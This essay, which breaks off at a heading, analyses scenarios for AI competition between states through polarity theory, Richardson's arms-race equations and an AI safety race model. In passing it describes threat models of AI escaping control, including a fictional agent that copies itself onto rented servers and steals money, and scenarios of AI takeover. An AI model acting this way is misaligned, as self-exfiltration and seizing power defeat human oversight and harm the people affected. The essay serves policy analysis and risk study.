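# Three scenarios for AI competition between states: two-power rivalry, competition among many powers, and shared restraint

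## What the three scenarios are and the terms they rest on

Governments treat advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of national power. The same systems that write software and speed up laboratory work can find security flaws in a rival's computer networks, help plan military operations and shorten the research behind new weapons. How states will compete over AI depends a good deal on how many are strong enough to influence the competition and whether they exercise restraint.

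Three scenarios cover many of the ways AI competition between states could go. In two-power rivalry, the United States and China are the only states that can build and run the most advanced AI at scale, and each measures itself against the other. In competition among many powers, several great powers and middle powers have serious AI capabilities. A middle power here is a state with substantial AI resources that cannot match the leaders on its own, such as France, India, Japan, South Korea or the United Arab Emirates. In shared restraint, rivals limit themselves because they fear a catastrophe that would harm all of them.

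In a two-power rivalry, the United States and China respond to each other's AI programs. If American intelligence learned that China had pooled its best laboratories' chips in one state project, for example, the United States might pool its own, and China might respond in its next budget. In competition among many powers, a European consortium, India and the Gulf states also have capable models of their own. An American response to China then also alarms India, and an agreement between the two leading powers leaves the others free to keep developing AI. Shared restraint might begin after an AI system accidentally escapes its developer's control by copying itself, if governments that had been racing agree to train nothing stronger until they understand what happened.

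### What the states would be competing for

In most of this writing, states compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Definitions differ in how much they require. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires performance equal to the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, requires the ability to do any intellectual task that humans can perform. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. A system could meet the CNAS definition well before RAND's, which helps explain why a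 few researchers say AGI has already arrived while many others expect it within a decade.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Segal still calls it hypothetical in *The AI Balance of Power*. (Since September 2026, US officials have also used the word more loosely, for advanced AI in general.) Strategists worry about it now because AI might speed up AI research, producing better AI that speeds up the research further. If this feedback loop ran fast enough, a lead of a few months might become one that no rival could close.

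A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals. Nuclear-armed states would find it very hard to gain such a lead over one another. Rendall and colleagues review analysts' concerns that AI might provide one by finding and destroying the submarines and mobile launchers that a rival's deterrent depends on, or by making possible a missile defence that stops every missile. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence ran them, and other writers who expect espionage to erase any lead before its owner could use it.

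Existential risk is the danger of human extinction or permanent loss of control over humanity's future. With AI, the usual worry is misalignment, which means a system pursuing goals its makers did not intend. Nobody has a firm estimate of the danger. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 evidence review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none.

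### Poles, balancing and races

Political scientists call the number of great powers in the international system its polarity, and each great power a pole. A bipolar system has two great powers and a multipolar system has three or more. Kenneth Waltz argued during the Cold War that bipolar systems are safer, and others have disputed this since. Scholars agree less on what makes a state a pole in AI. In *The New Bipolar World of AI*, Tugendhat looks at whether a country can design, train, operate, secure and deploy its own foundational systems, rather than whether it has access to good tools. He finds that power, by this test, is concentrating in the United States and China.

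A state that faces a stronger rival can build up its own power, which is called internal balancing, or gain allies, which is called external balancing. In AI, internal balancing means getting more chips, building more data centres and training more researchers. American cooperation with Japan and South Korea to keep advanced chip technology from China is an example of external balancing. This cooperation matters because no single country controls the whole supply chain.

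States balance against one another because no authority stands above them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) traces the competition to this insecurity rather than to a desire to dominate, since a government that cannot count on help relies on its own strength. Its neighbours can see the data centre it builds but not its motives. A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so that they respond in kind. AI probably makes this dilemma worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI cannot easily be counted, as planes or missiles can, and that assessments of what AI systems can do are imprecise, so two governments may reach quite different conclusions about who is ahead.

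An arms race is a build-up in which each side's increase is a response to the other's. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend to reject the label for AI competition as a whole, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. The label is too broad when it covers uses such as hospital diagnostic software, but a state can still build up general-purpose computing in response to a rival's build-up.

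A harder objection to calling the rivalry an arms race is that American companies may be building so many data centres mainly to beat one another to customers, not in response to China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the United States and China are not really in a race, and that private American firms have used the story of one to attract resources and argue for lighter regulation. Rendall and colleagues, who worry a great deal about a race, likewise think that China does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first. Showing that the two countries are in an arms race, and not just rivals, therefore requires evidence that each is reacting to the other.

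Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis would gain an advantage by striking first. If both sides believe that whoever strikes first will win, even a government that wants peace has a reason to strike, whether or not the belief is correct.

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, though the attacker may not expect to be attacked soon. Pavel and colleagues base one of their scenarios, "Mushroom Cloud Computing", on this logic. Beijing sees the American lead growing while export controls deny China the chips it needs, and decides to act, perhaps against Taiwan, before the gap becomes permanent. They compare China's situation with Japan's before Pearl Harbor, but add that China's nuclear weapons and its ties to the world economy might moderate the impulse to attack.

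### Two distributions of power and one way of behaving

Two-power rivalry and competition among many powers are structural scenarios. They describe how power is spread among states, not who leads those states or what the leaders intend. Shared restraint describes how states behave. We can't tell from the number of great powers whether they are holding back, and the same powers could hold back in one decade and race in the next. Listing the three as rival forecasts therefore confuses the question of how power is spread with the question of how states behave.

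*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) describes Washington's defining choice as one between a US-led project for unilateral advantage and a multilateral control regime that includes China. The United States and China are the leading contenders under both options, but they behave differently. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also illustrates this difference with a game model in which cooperation may become possible once cumulative dangers such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation are added.

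Restraint here means a limit a state accepts on its own AI development or use because it expects rivals to accept one too. This excludes governments that build slowly because they lack chips or plan to copy the leader later. It also excludes a leader that slows down alone because it is far enough ahead to do so safely.

Crossing the two questions gives four cases.

| | No shared restraint | Shared restraint |
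|---|---|---|
| Two powers | The United States and China build against each other and deny each other chips and know-how | The two agree on limits, and each watches the other for cheating |
| Many powers | Several states and blocs compete, copy one another and change partners | A common regime binds them, and its members must also deal with states that stay outside |

*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains detailed fiction that fits three of the four. The stories are planning exercises, so an agreement that collapses in one of them is not evidence that a real one would collapse.

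"Arms race" is the story for two powers without restraint. An American president, worried about a Chinese company close behind, brings three leading laboratories together in secret government data centres. China finds out, merges its companies into a consortium with the state, and later steals the American models' weights (the trained parameters that make a model work). In response, the United States tightens controls on chipmaking equipment and then launches a cyberattack on the Chinese complex's power supply. China retaliates against power grids near American data centres. It eventually proposes a pause on military AI, which the United States refuses because nobody could check compliance.

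CFG's "Diplomacy" begins with the same two leaders and an accident in which a commercial AI agent named Nova copies itself onto rented servers and collects about $140,000, mostly through scams and theft, before its developer and the authorities shut it down. Just over a year later, the American and Chinese presidents agree to stop their companies from publicly releasing more capable models and to ban open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) above a certain size. This restraint between two powers is only partial, because neither gives up developing models internally. In one ending, the two start competing again in the name of confidence-building, when Washington approves a twelve-month "controlled pilot" of a powerful research system and Beijing does the same within days.

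In the other ending of "Diplomacy", the agreement widens into a treaty among the United States, the European Union, China and dozens of other countries. Companies may build models up to a set level of capability if they have a licence and undergo regular inspections. The members review the level every year and can raise it only by a supermajority. This is restraint among many powers, and the problem that follows also involves many powers, because a state outside the treaty tries to steal a licensed company's model.

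"The Wild Frontier" by Pavel and colleagues is the most extreme picture of many powers competing without restraint. In it, AGI turns out to be cheap, chips and models spread past any government's control, and states contend with corporations and armed or criminal groups as well as with each other. The many-powers scenario also includes less extreme cases, such as half a dozen governments with their own models and no common rules.

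### The two outcomes outside the grid

All four cases assume that at least two states can still check one another and that people control those states' AI, though either assumption could fail.

One state might achieve dominance. International politics is anarchic in the technical sense that nobody rules over the states, and Rendall and colleagues argue that a state with a decisive advantage through superintelligence could replace that anarchy with a hierarchy. The balance of power would end because other states could no longer counter the dominant one. If rivals can still deter a country with a clear lead in AI, that country has not achieved dominance and remains inside the grid.

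The balance could also end if humans lose control over AI, because states would no longer hold the decisive power. In that case, according to the same paper, superintelligence "might itself become the hierarch". Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that the key danger is the permanent, collective disempowerment of nearly all humans, whether by one AI system or by many that compete and coordinate with each other. He calls the case with many systems "multipolar", referring to the number of AI systems rather than states, so a world that is multipolar in his sense might contain no great powers at all.

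Both outcomes matter inside the grid because governments act on their fear of them. Fear that a rival will achieve dominance is a reason to race, or to attack before it does, though some American strategists would welcome American dominance. Fear of losing control is a reason for restraint, since that catastrophe would harm the winner of the race as well as the losers. A government can hold both fears at once. In CFG's "Diplomacy", the American president's advisers are split over whether the greatest threat to the country is AI itself or China.

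### How other scenario sets divide the future

In July 2025, RAND published eight AGI futures by Pavel and colleagues, who drew on existing literature and 26 interviews and chose the futures for their impact rather than their likelihood. The futures vary along two axes. The first is centralisation, meaning whether several actors race closely towards AGI or one actor leads. The second is the geopolitical result. AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development halts.

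"Cold War 2" is the paper's version of two-power rivalry. In this scenario, AGI stays so expensive that the United States and China crowd out other contenders. Each tries to cut off the other's access to research and hardware, but both develop roughly equivalent systems. The scenario counts as a gain for America's adversaries because the United States loses its clear economic and military edge.

In "The New '90s", AI favours attackers over defenders, so the US government takes direct control of development instead of letting the technology spread. Other countries are more than a year behind the US in building AGI and several years behind in using it, and the US government decides who gets access.

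"The Corked Bottle" starts with an AI accident, such as a malfunction that damages critical infrastructure. A treaty follows, with international monitoring of data centres. The United States and China both sign it, but each quietly evades it and suspects the other of doing the same. AI development slows but does not stop.

RAND's scenarios differ in who gains, which the grid does not specify. A two-power race stays in the same cell of the grid whichever side it favours. But RAND's set does not separate two powers from many, so "Cold War 2" and "The Wild Frontier" share a row. The scenarios in the one-actor row are mostly at or outside the limits of what the grid covers. In "The New '90s" and its Chinese counterpart, the leading state approaches dominance but does not overpower its rivals, and in "The AGI Coup" AI systems take over.

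The *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026) also arrives at eight worlds, but in a different way. Jake Sullivan was US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman previously built AI systems in the US government. Sullivan and Feldman argue that every confident policy rests on hidden assumptions about whether AI progress leads to superintelligence or levels off for a long time, whether breakthroughs are hard or easy to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier or plans to imitate and sell cheaply later. Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight combinations.

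The grid holds all three of these variables fixed. Sullivan and Feldman instead fix the number of main rivals at two, and acknowledge that their matrix would have to change if other actors emerged. Yet their variables affect which cell of the grid the world ends up in. The clearest example is easy copying, which lets latecomers in and pushes a two-power world towards a many-power one. China's intentions determine whether a two-power world without restraint contains an arms race or only an American sprint.

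Their essay treats restraint as a policy that looks better in some possible worlds than in others, which fits the view of restraint as conduct. Where superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing, they call a mutual restraint agreement plausible but fragile, because the two sides distrust each other, compliance is hard to verify and breaking the agreement brings rewards. If copying is easy, they think a deal might be more viable, because both governments would fear the technology reaching rogue states and non-state groups. If copying is hard but China is not racing, the United States could slow down by itself. They do not expect this to last, because China would probably start racing as soon as the United States reached superintelligence.

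CFG builds five scenarios, each with two endings, mainly from two variables: whether progress is gradual or fast because AI automates AI research, and whether one dominant actor leads advanced development or several compete. The scenarios range from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion, the runaway form of the feedback loop described earlier. The grid holds speed fixed, but speed affects how much any of its cells matter. In "Plateau", where progress stalls, officials conclude that AI will not deliver a decisive military edge, and talk of an arms race fades even though Washington and Beijing are as hostile as before.

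CFG also varies who the actors are, while the grid counts only states. In "Big AI", a handful of American companies dominate. In one ending, those still operating in Europe hint that they might leave, which would cripple the European economy because European users have almost no alternatives. On the grid, this would appear only as an American advantage over Europe, even though the companies are doing the bargaining.

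## How the number of great powers affects war and arms races

Scholars have disagreed since 1964 about whether war is less likely with two great powers or with several. That year, the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that two were safer, while Karl Deutsch of Yale and J. David Singer of the University of Michigan argued that several were. Most later work takes one of these sides or tries to combine them.

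Each side claims its preferred system is more "stable", but the word has had more than one meaning. Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, call a system stable if it is likely to keep its essential features, with no state becoming dominant, most states surviving and no large-scale war. In his 1964 article, Waltz also used the word to cover peace. In his 1979 book, he separated stability from peace and called a system stable as long as nobody rules over the states and the number of great powers does not change in a way that matters.

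By Waltz's later definition, which measures stability by how long a system lasts, multipolar Europe was very stable. Mearsheimer (1990), in *Why We Will Soon Miss The Cold War*, dates it from 1648 to 1945, a period full of destructive wars. The bipolar system that followed lasted less than fifty years, but its two leading powers never fought each other directly. A system can last a long time without being peaceful, and most of the dispute since 1964 has been about peace.

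### Waltz's case for two powers

Waltz argues that great powers often get into wars because they misjudge who is stronger or who will fight. Waltz (2000) writes that uncertainty about states' relative capabilities multiplies as their number grows, and that the strength and cohesion of coalitions are hard to estimate. In a system of two great powers, each government has only one rival to assess, but in a system of five, a government planning for war has to guess whether each of the other four will join it, oppose it or stay out, which makes 81 possible line-ups.

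Two great powers also balance each other mainly by building up their own strength, because no ally could add enough to change the result. Waltz thought this made errors less likely than relying on allies would, because a government can judge its own strength and a single rival's better than it can judge whether a coalition will hold together.

In a two-power rivalry, neither power depends on its allies for survival, so neither has to follow an ally into a war it does not want. In 1956 Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt after it nationalised the Suez Canal. The United States opposed Britain and France, its two main allies, and put financial pressure on Britain until both withdrew. It could do this because it did not need British or French forces to match the Soviet Union.

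Waltz's last premise is that when there are only two powers, each knows that no one else can stop the other. Each is therefore likely to respond early to a challenge. The drawback is that each superpower overreacts, treating small events in distant countries as threats. Waltz accepted this but thought miscalculation was more dangerous, because it could lead to a general war, while overreaction would cost money and perhaps lead to some limited wars.

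This is probably the weakest step in his argument. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the superpowers came close to nuclear war over missiles that the Soviet Union had placed on a minor ally's territory. The crisis was dangerous because each superpower watched the other so closely and felt that it had to respond, not because anyone had miscounted the great powers or misjudged a coalition.

Two of his premises are also in tension. If minor allies matter so little, it is unclear why superpowers should overreact to threats against them. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, argue that a superpower in a bipolar system has reason to defend such allies only in proportion to the power at stake, which is always small. They attribute the costlier interventions of the Cold War to domestic politics and mistaken ideas, and call bipolarity "an ameliorator rather than a panacea".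 This makes the theory consistent, but the theory then explains the absence of a third world war much better than it explains the Vietnam War.

Mearsheimer's *Back to the Future* (1990) applied the case for bipolarity to Europe as the Cold War was ending. He expected major crises and wars to become more likely there once the superpowers had left. One reason was that more great powers have more relationships that could break down. Two powers have only one, while five have ten, because *n* powers form *n*(*n*−1)/2 pairs. He also argued that power is harder to keep in balance among several states, because two of them can combine against a third.

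In *Primed for Peace*, Van Evera disagreed with Mearsheimer's forecast, though he described him as "a qualified pessimist" who did not expect a complete return to the old dangers. Van Evera thought the main causes of Europe's earlier wars, including militarism and extreme nationalism, had largely faded. If he is right, the same number of great powers could be dangerous in one century and fairly safe in another.

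### Deutsch and Singer's case for many powers

Deutsch and Singer also count pairs of states but, unlike Mearsheimer, conclude that more powers make war less likely. In their view, each additional pair gives two governments another opportunity to deal with each other, and these dealings create ties that cut across any single quarrel. A state might dispute a border with its neighbour but also trade with it and need its help against a third state. With only two powers, a gain for one tends to look like a loss for the other, and neither risks losing a third power's friendship by fighting.

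Their argument requires states to remain free to change partners. Alliances reduce that freedom because members have less room to deal with states on the other side. Six powers in two rigid alliances may have hardly more cross-cutting ties than two powers do.

Deutsch and Singer also argue that a quarrel needs some minimum share of a government's attention before it can escalate to war. Governments have only so many analysts, ministers and hours. If a government divides its attention equally among its rivals, its only rival gets all of it in a system of two powers, while each rival gets half in a system of three and a quarter in a system of five. Beyond a certain number of powers, few quarrels would get enough attention to escalate.

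However, a frightened government does not divide its attention equally among the other powers. In 1912 Britain moved battleships from the Mediterranean to home waters because it had come to see the German fleet as the main danger, even though it had several other great powers to think about. Inattention can also be dangerous if nobody is closely watching a state that is preparing to attack.

The two sides also make different assumptions about uncertainty. Waltz expects it to cause fatal errors. Deutsch and Singer's view makes more sense if uncertainty makes leaders cautious, because a leader who cannot tell who will join a war may decide not to start one. Leaders differ in how they treat risk and could respond either way, so even if having many powers creates more uncertainty, it does not necessarily cause more war.

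### Following allies and relying on them

Dependence on allies can lead to two opposite mistakes. Chain-ganging happens when a state is dragged into an ally's war because it could not survive the ally's defeat. Buck-passing happens when states leave others to resist a rising power. They may want to save money and lives, or hope to end up stronger while the others exhaust themselves.

Waltz thought that many-power systems encourage both too much commitment to allies and too little. Christensen and Snyder see a problem here, since a government cannot use a theory that predicts both mistakes to work out which one to guard against. They solve it by adding one variable, leaders' beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage.

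If attack seems to have the advantage, a state expects its ally to collapse quickly without help, so it commits itself in advance and joins the fighting at once, which is called chain-ganging. If defence seems to have the advantage, the state expects its ally to hold out alone and the war to weaken the aggressor. It can therefore wait, which leads to buck-passing. Christensen and Snyder expect neither mistake in a system with two great powers, whether attack or defence has the advantage, because a superpower can survive the loss of a small ally and cannot expect a small ally to stop the other superpower.

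### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, developed a mathematical model of arms races. For two identical states that hold *x* and *y* units of arms, the equations are:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *kx* − *ay* + *g*

The left-hand side is the rate at which a state's arms change. Each state arms by *k* for every unit its rival holds. It disarms by *a* for every unit of its own, because arms are expensive. It also has a fixed grievance *g*, which leads it to arm even if its rival has no arms.

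With *n* identical states that all regard one another as rivals, each state has *n*−1 rivals. If every state holds *x* units, each one's arms change at the rate (*n*−1)*kx* − *ax* + *g*. Setting this to zero gives the level at which the race would settle:

*x* = *g* / (*a* − (*n*−1)*k*)

The arms race settles at a steady level only if *a* is greater than (*n*−1)*k*, that is, if the cost of arms restrains each state more than its rivals' arms provoke it. The condition is the same if one state starts ahead or behind, because the gaps between identical states close over time.

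Suppose *a* is 1, *k* is 0.4 and *g* is 1. Two states settle at 1/(1−0.4), or about 1.67 units each. Three states settle at 1/(1−0.8), or 5 units each, which raises the total from about 3.3 units to 15. With four states, (*n*−1)*k* is 1.2, which is more than *a*, so there is no equilibrium and arms grow without limit.

Deutsch and Singer's premise about attention removes this effect. If each government divides its attention equally among its rivals, *k* becomes 0.4/(*n*−1). All the rivals together then provoke the same response as a single rival, and the level stays at 1.67 for any number of states.

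The truth may lie between these assumptions, with governments paying less attention to each rival as the number grows but more to rivals in total. The middle column of the table shows one such case, in which *k* is 0.4 divided by the square root of the number of rivals.

| Number of states | Arms per state if attention to each rival stays the same | Arms per state if it falls partly | Arms per state if it is divided equally |
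|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.30 | 1.67 |
| 4 | No equilibrium | 3.26 | 1.67 |
| 5 | No equilibrium | 5 | 1.67 |
| 8 | No equilibrium | No equilibrium | 1.67 |

So the model does not show that many powers arm more than two do. The result depends on how *k* changes as rivals are added, which depends partly on the weapons. If a state has to keep most of its army on one border, states elsewhere can ignore much of it. But a fleet that can sail anywhere threatens every state with a coast, and each may respond to the whole fleet.

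The calculation for four states also assumes that all four are hostile to one another. If they form two alliances, and allies do not arm against each other, each state has only two rivals and the race settles at 5 units each. If each state also cuts its own arms by 0.4 for every unit its ally holds, the level falls back to 1.67. Alliances can therefore slow an arms race, but in the second case this is because each state leaves part of its defence to its ally, a mild form of buck-passing.

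The equations do not model war directly. Real governments run out of money, negotiate or fight long before their arms become infinite, and they can change their minds. Richardson said that his equations describe what people would do if they did not stop to think. He tested them on the military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary from 1909 to 1913 and found a close fit, but he treated the four countries as two blocs, and five years of budgets are very little evidence.

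### Europe before 1914

Europe had six great powers in 1914: Britain, France, Russia, Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy. Waltz used the outbreak of the First World War as his main example of chain-ganging. He argued that Germany had to support Austria-Hungary because losing its only dependable ally would have left it alone in the middle of Europe, and that Russia had to support France because a German victory over France would have been a defeat for Russia too.

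Christensen and Snyder add that leaders on all sides overestimated the advantages of attack. Alfred von Schlieffen's war plan for Germany called for quickly defeating France and then turning to Russia. Schlieffen feared that France would easily break through German defences if most of the German army went east. Attacking France first guaranteed that a war in Eastern Europe would immediately involve France. It also left few German troops facing Russia at the start, which made Germany depend even more on Austria-Hungary.

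French leaders had a similar fear. Russia had given France only lukewarm support in a confrontation with Germany over Morocco in 1911, and they decided to strengthen the alliance almost regardless of the consequences. When Austria-Hungary mobilised part of its army during the Balkan crisis of November 1912, Russia wanted to avoid escalation, partly because a review had found its military stocks too low for a war. The French defence minister complained to the Russian military attaché that Russia's response was too weak. The future president Raymond Poincaré told the Russian ambassador that France would go to war if Russia did.

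*Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (2011) draws on research into how allies restrain each other to reject both the logic of chain-ganging and the use of the First World War as an example of it. The French behaviour that Christensen and Snyder describe gives this objection some support. If anything, France was pushing Russia towards war in 1912, rather than being dragged along unwillingly. Germany could have held Austria-Hungary back in July 1914, but likewise encouraged it to act against Serbia. A state that urges its ally on may fear losing that ally, as the theory predicts, but it may also want the war for reasons of its own.

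Waltz's argument about miscalculation fits this case better. German leaders were unsure whether Britain would fight, and some hoped until very late that it would stay out. Italy was formally allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary but declared neutrality, then joined the other side in 1915. Two great powers that did not need allies could not have made these particular mistakes.

The First World War is weaker evidence against Deutsch and Singer than it seems, because by 1914 most of the great powers belonged to one of two camps and many of the cross-cutting ties on which their argument relies had gone. But those camps had formed in a system of many powers, whose members chose alliances because they felt insecure. Deutsch and Singer still need a reason to think that several powers will stay flexible when they are frightened, and the years before 1914 do not provide one.

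### The 1930s

The great powers behaved differently before the Second World War. When Germany sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to lead the opposition to Hitler. Some British and French leaders later hoped that Germany and the Soviet Union would balance each other or fight to exhaustion. Stalin said in March 1939 that the Soviet Union would not pull other countries' chestnuts out of the fire. Hitler was able to take on his opponents one at a time.

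Christensen and Snyder attribute the change to the memory of the trenches. Leaders who had lived through the stalemate of 1914–18 expected defence to win again, so they thought they could safely wait. In both periods leaders were almost exactly wrong, believing in attack in 1914, when defence was strong, and in defence in the late 1930s, when attack had become much more effective.

Christensen and Snyder answer two alternative explanations well. A common one is that France and the Soviet Union distrusted each other's ideology too much to form an alliance, but republican France and autocratic Russia had formed one before 1914. The other is that an independent Poland lay between the Soviet Union and Germany, which made it hard for the Soviets to help, but Stalin continued to leave the fighting to others after September 1939, when he and Hitler shared a border. Still, Christensen and Snyder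 use a two-valued variable to explain two outcomes they knew in advance, so their theory needs other cases before anyone can rely on it much.

The 1930s are strong evidence against the idea that divided attention keeps the peace. Britain had to watch Germany, Italy and Japan at the same time, which made it harder to respond fully to any of them. In Richardson's terms, Britain's *k* towards Germany was low for years. A low *k* keeps everyone's arms low when all states are alike, but Hitler's Germany had a far larger *g* than its neighbours, and the other powers' slow responses gave it time to get ahead.

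### The Cold War and nuclear weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union competed for more than four decades without fighting each other directly, which is the best evidence for Waltz's argument that two-power systems are more stable. Each could also absorb large changes in its alliances. China allied with the Soviet Union after its communist revolution in 1949 and broke with it about a decade later, and neither change led to general war between the superpowers.

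Bipolarity has a weaker record on limited wars. Mearsheimer accepts that the Korean and Vietnam wars, which together killed millions of people, were by-products of the Cold War. Bipolarity also did not prevent a huge arms race. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 nuclear warheads in the 1960s and the Soviet one at about 40,000 in the 1980s. This fits Deutsch and Singer's point about attention, since each superpower had one main rival and could focus almost entirely on it.

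Many scholars think that nuclear weapons, not bipolarity, prevented war between the superpowers during the Cold War. Each superpower could have destroyed the other even after suffering a first strike, so neither could hope to gain from a major war, however many great powers there were. Waltz himself wrote in 1979 that nuclear weapons reinforced the stability of a two-power balance. Mearsheimer attributes the long peace in Europe to bipolarity, rough military equality between the superpowers, and nuclear weapons. All three were present together for most of the period, so it is very hard to say how much each contributed.

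To separate the effects of bipolarity from those of nuclear weapons, we would need bipolar systems without nuclear weapons or multipolar systems with them. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and no general war broke out in those years, but the Soviet Union was recovering from enormous losses and had good reason to avoid one. Earlier pairs of leading powers fought long and ruinous wars, including Athens and Sparta in the fifth century BC and Rome and Carthage in the third.

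Waltz's supporters can answer that Athens and Sparta were not self-sufficient, as the superpowers were. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, points out that Sparta had to heed its allies' concerns, particularly Corinth's, for fear that they would defect. The distinction is fair and fits Waltz's premise about allies. But if only self-sufficient powers count, the Cold War may be the only clear case of bipolarity in history, and because the superpowers also had nuclear weapons, it is hard to separate the effects of the two.

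Evidence from conflicts between nuclear-armed states outside a superpower rivalry is limited too. China and the Soviet Union fought on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in Kargil in 1999, but both conflicts stayed small. This suggests that nuclear weapons can limit a war outside a superpower rivalry, though it doesn't show that they would do so among five or six nuclear-armed great powers. Nuclear weapons could also make chain-ganging less likely among many powers, because a state that can deter an invasion by itself has less need to save its allies.

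### What statistical studies have found

Statistical studies have not settled the question. In 1972 Singer, with Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey, compared the distribution of power among the major powers with the amount of war they experienced between 1820 and 1965. Greater concentration of power was associated with more war in the nineteenth century but less in the twentieth. This reversal gives little support to any general law, and concentration of power is in any case only a rough substitute for the number of great powers. Comparisons of many historical systems have found that bipolar systems have fewer but longer wars than multipolar ones, so the answer may also depend on whether we count wars or years of war.

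"Bipolar" can mean that two states hold most of the power or that several states have formed two camps. Waltz's argument is about the distribution of power, while Deutsch and Singer's is mainly about alliances. When researchers measure the two separately, they find support for key elements of both arguments, so the two sides disagree less than they appear to. Two dominant powers may be safer than several, and loose alliances may be safer than two rigid camps. On this reading, Europe in 1914 had the worst combination, with several great powers divided into two camps.

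Recent work also complicates Deutsch and Singer's claim that ties between states keep the peace. Joseph Ruggiero, a doctoral candidate at Princeton, used data on international disputes from 1816 to 2014 to study why some wars draw in other countries. He finds that economic ties keep wars smaller by discouraging outsiders from joining. But these ties also lead to more attacks, because an attacker that expects outsiders to stay away has less to fear. His model suggests that China is becoming less willing to go to war over Taiwan, because it is more likely to face American opposition and less likely to get Russian support.

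There are very few cases to compare. In *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity* (2025), Toft, who defends Waltz's approach, quotes the critic Randall Schweller's complaint that polarity has changed only twice. Toft counts four changes since 1900, including one he thinks is under way. Even with four, anything else that changed at the same time, such as nuclear weapons after 1945, could explain any difference in war. Studies of thousands of disputes have the same problem, because the disputes happened under only a few distributions of power.

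Researchers also disagree about how many great powers there are at any time. Toft reports that scholars describe today's system as unipolar, bipolar or multipolar, depending on how they measure power. Russia matches the United States in military manpower but spends less than a tenth as much on its military, so whether it counts as a great power can depend on how each measure is weighted. The number can also vary by region. Richey (2020), in *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific*, treats the Indo-Asia-Pacific as multipolar, even though he thinks the rivalry between the United States and China leaves American allies less room to hedge between them.

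Vasquez argues in *The Power of Power Politics* that the whole tradition of explaining war by the distribution of power has done badly in statistical tests. That judgement covers many hypotheses besides polarity, and the evidence on polarity itself is too thin to confirm or rule out either side. Waltz's mechanisms are visible in particular crises, especially the misjudgements about allies in 1914 and the failure to resist Germany in the 1930s, but nobody has shown that two powers are safer in general.

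AI could change several of the premises in this debate. Waltz assumes that two powers can measure each other fairly well, but AI capabilities are harder to count than warships, so even two powers might make serious mistakes. He also assumes that great powers can do without their allies, which is less convincing when advanced chips come from a supply chain that no single country controls. Deutsch and Singer assume that attention is scarce. If AI systems could follow every rival's military programme at once, governments might respond fully to each of them, and *k* would no longer fall as the number of rivals grew. If leaders came to believe that AI favoured attackers, Christensen and Snyder's theory would predict chain-ganging in a system of many powers. If AI weakened nuclear deterrence, peace between two rival powers would depend on bipolarity alone, and the Cold War peace may have been due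 to nuclear weapons. Models of how competitors trade safety for speed in a technology race rest on different premises.

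## How the number of competitors affects safety in a technology race

In the arms races that Richardson modelled, the main danger is that someone will use the weapons. A race to build a new technology adds the danger that the winner's own system may cause a disaster. A government that rushes an AI system into use before its engineers can control it could harm its own citizens as well as its rivals'. All the competitors would therefore be safer if the winner were careful, but a competitor that takes more care is less likely to win.

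The physicists who built the first atomic bomb faced a version of this problem. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller calculated that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations were flawed, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) recounts that the physicists kept worrying until they tested the bomb in 1945. Fear of a German bomb had driven the project, though Germany had surrendered before the test.

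### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents a simple model of such a race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's precautions matter, because no other team gets to switch on an AI.

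A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Enmity in this sense depends on both how much the teams dislike each other and how bad the disaster would be. A government that expects a disaster to cause human extinction, and a rival's victory to reduce its influence somewhat, has an *e* close to 0. But officials may not think this way during a race. Rendall and colleagues suggest that they might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival.

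### When everyone knows who is ahead

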